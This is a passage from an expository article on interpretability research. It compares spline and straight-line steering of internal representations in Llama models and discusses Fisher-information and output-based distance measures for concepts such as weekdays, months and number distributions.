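If the days lay on a flat circle and the model's output depended only on the vector's direction, these jumps would not occur. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday points in the same direction as the midpoint of the arc, which lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. The jumps therefore suggest that the loop bends through further dimensions, as Modell and colleagues found, or that the days have nearly separate directions.

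The orderly sequence on the spline is less surprising, because the spline passes through the average vector for each day, and inserting the average for Tuesday should make the model answer "Tuesday". A spline through the days in a scrambled order would probably produce the answers in that order. Joining the same averages with straight segments would show whether the smooth curve between them matters. This control would be useful because Gupta and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B has seven separate states for the days.

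To measure how natural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues added up the outputs' distances from the fitted output curve along each route. They used the Bhattacharyya distance, which for two output distributions p and q is minus the logarithm of the cosine similarity between √p and √q. On weekdays, the total was 0.34 for the spline and 0.93 for the straight line; on ages, the totals were 5.21 and 13.49. On average over the four tasks, the spline's total was lower by a factor of 2.8.

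But the two interventions differed in more than their route. On the spline, the researchers replaced only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's own vector. On the straight line, they replaced the whole vector. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, restricted both routes to the 64 components, using the instruction-tuned version of the same model and several wordings of each question. The advantage almost disappeared:

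| Task | Distance from natural outputs, spline | Distance from natural outputs, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.1011 | 0.1014 |
| Months | 0.1152 | 0.1116 |
| Letters | 0.0232 | 0.0261 |
| Ages | 0.2076 | 0.1882 |

Much of the original difference may therefore come from how much of the vector the researchers replaced. The new comparison is not decisive either, because neither route moved the model reliably. For days of the week, both routes ended with the intended day as the most probable answer for only 29% of pairs. Where the spline did move the model, it produced 82% of the months expected in between and 95% of the ages, but only 37% of the days.

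Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for internal vectors that would produce it, starting from a straight line. The search did not use the internal curve, but its solutions moved towards that curve. The R² between solution and curve was 0.75 to 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters, and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. This is better evidence of a link than the forward experiment, because the search was not required to pass through each day's average. The solutions could still differ from the curve in other ways, because the R² only measures movement in the few directions that the curve occupies.

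### Distance as effect on predictions

The comparison in Llama needs averages, splines and a list of possible answers. Several methods avoid these by measuring the effect of very small changes. If δ is a small change to an internal vector h, the resulting change in the output is

KL(p_h ‖ p_{h+δ}) ≈ ½ δᵀGδ

where G is the *Fisher information* matrix at h. The length of a small step is then √(δᵀGδ), so a step that leaves the predictions unchanged has length zero. For small changes, the KL divergence is about four times the squared Hellinger distance. If both use the same set of possible outputs, Fisher and Hellinger path lengths therefore differ only by a constant factor.

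In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compute G for any layer as JᵀHJ, where H is the Fisher information at the last layer and the matrix J describes how the last layer responds to small changes at the earlier one. They point out that this formula follows from the model itself, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their geometry to data. Picozzi checked the approximation in 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt. The measured change in the output was 0.95 to 1.22 times the predicted change, with a median ratio of 1.000.

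In *Fisher-IRG*, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) show how much this distance can differ from straight-line distance. They rewrote 1,800 sentences, sometimes keeping the meaning and sometimes changing it, then matched rewrites of each kind that moved the internal vector by nearly the same straight-line distance. In 5.8% of the matched cases in a Llama 3 model and 24.1% in a Mistral model, the rewrite that changed the meaning altered the model's predictions at least twice as much as the one that kept it. Straight-line distance therefore does not determine the effect on predictions, although it may still be a fair guide in most cases.

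They then looked for the 16 directions in which predictions respond most strongly to changes in meaning relative to changes in wording. Across seven language models, copying the components along these directions from a sentence with a different meaning changed the output by an average KL divergence of 3.79, compared with 0.003 when they were copied from a paraphrase. Copying everything else from the sentence with a different meaning changed the output by 2.04, so the 16 directions hold only part of the meaning.

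In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati and colleagues studied a concept whose output distances we can calculate. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched that distribution. The internal vectors for means from 300 to 700 lay along a curve, as did those for different standard deviations. When the researchers moved a vector in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700, the predictions became too spread out along the way. Moving it along a fitted spline kept the spread much closer to its original value. Sarfati and colleagues take this as support for Park and colleagues' proposal to measure distance by the difference between outputs.

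For exact normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the cosine similarity of the square-root outputs (which are functions here, not lists) is

exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(8σ²))

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the means. This is a smooth function of squared distance, so the ideal outputs satisfy the second hypothesis exactly, with g′(0) = −1/(8σ²). If the mean stays fixed and the standard deviation varies, the similarity depends only on the ratio of the two standard deviations. The distance from 20 to 40 is then the same as from 100 to 200, so the natural metric for spread is logarithmic. This calculation goes beyond the paper, but it illustrates how outputs can suggest a candidate metric before anyone looks at the internal vectors. A researcher could then run the direct test on those vectors with a metric that they did not help to choose.

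Sarfati and colleagues also distinguish the positions of the vectors from how later layers could use them. They trained a linear probe for each mean and found that the cosine similarity between probes changed smoothly with the mean. These similarities compare the directions useful for telling the means apart, and may differ from the similarities between the vectors themselves.

### Dependence on the question

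Output distances also vary with the prompt, whereas the calendar distance between two days is fixed. If a prompt asks which day it is, Monday and Tuesday lead to different answers. If it asks whether it is the weekend, both lead to "no", and the output distance between them is close to zero.

The distances between outputs also depend on how confident the model is. If a model always gave the correct day a probability of 1, every pair of different days would be at Hellinger distance 1, and the outputs would not reflect the order of the week. Llama's outputs form a loop because the model gives some probability to neighbouring days. As models become more certain of simple answers, their outputs will carry less information about this order. Harder questions can restore that information. Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B for days up to 20 days ahead, which made its answers less certain,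 and found a separate circle of days for each range of additions.

Distances between outputs agree better across models than internal distances do. Picozzi compared how ten models arranged the same set of text passages. The rank correlation between models averaged 0.88 for distances between outputs and 0.62 for distances between middle-layer vectors. Some of the agreement between outputs is expected, because training pushes all the models towards the same predictions.

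All these methods use only the model's next-token predictions. Wurgaft and colleagues chose tasks in which the next token is the concept itself, and they leave less direct concepts, such as sycophancy, to future work. In ordinary text, a model may store a year that doesn't affect its output until several sentences later, when it has to choose a tense or a price. Two such years could have very different vectors but lead to the same next token, in which case the output-based distance between them would be zero.
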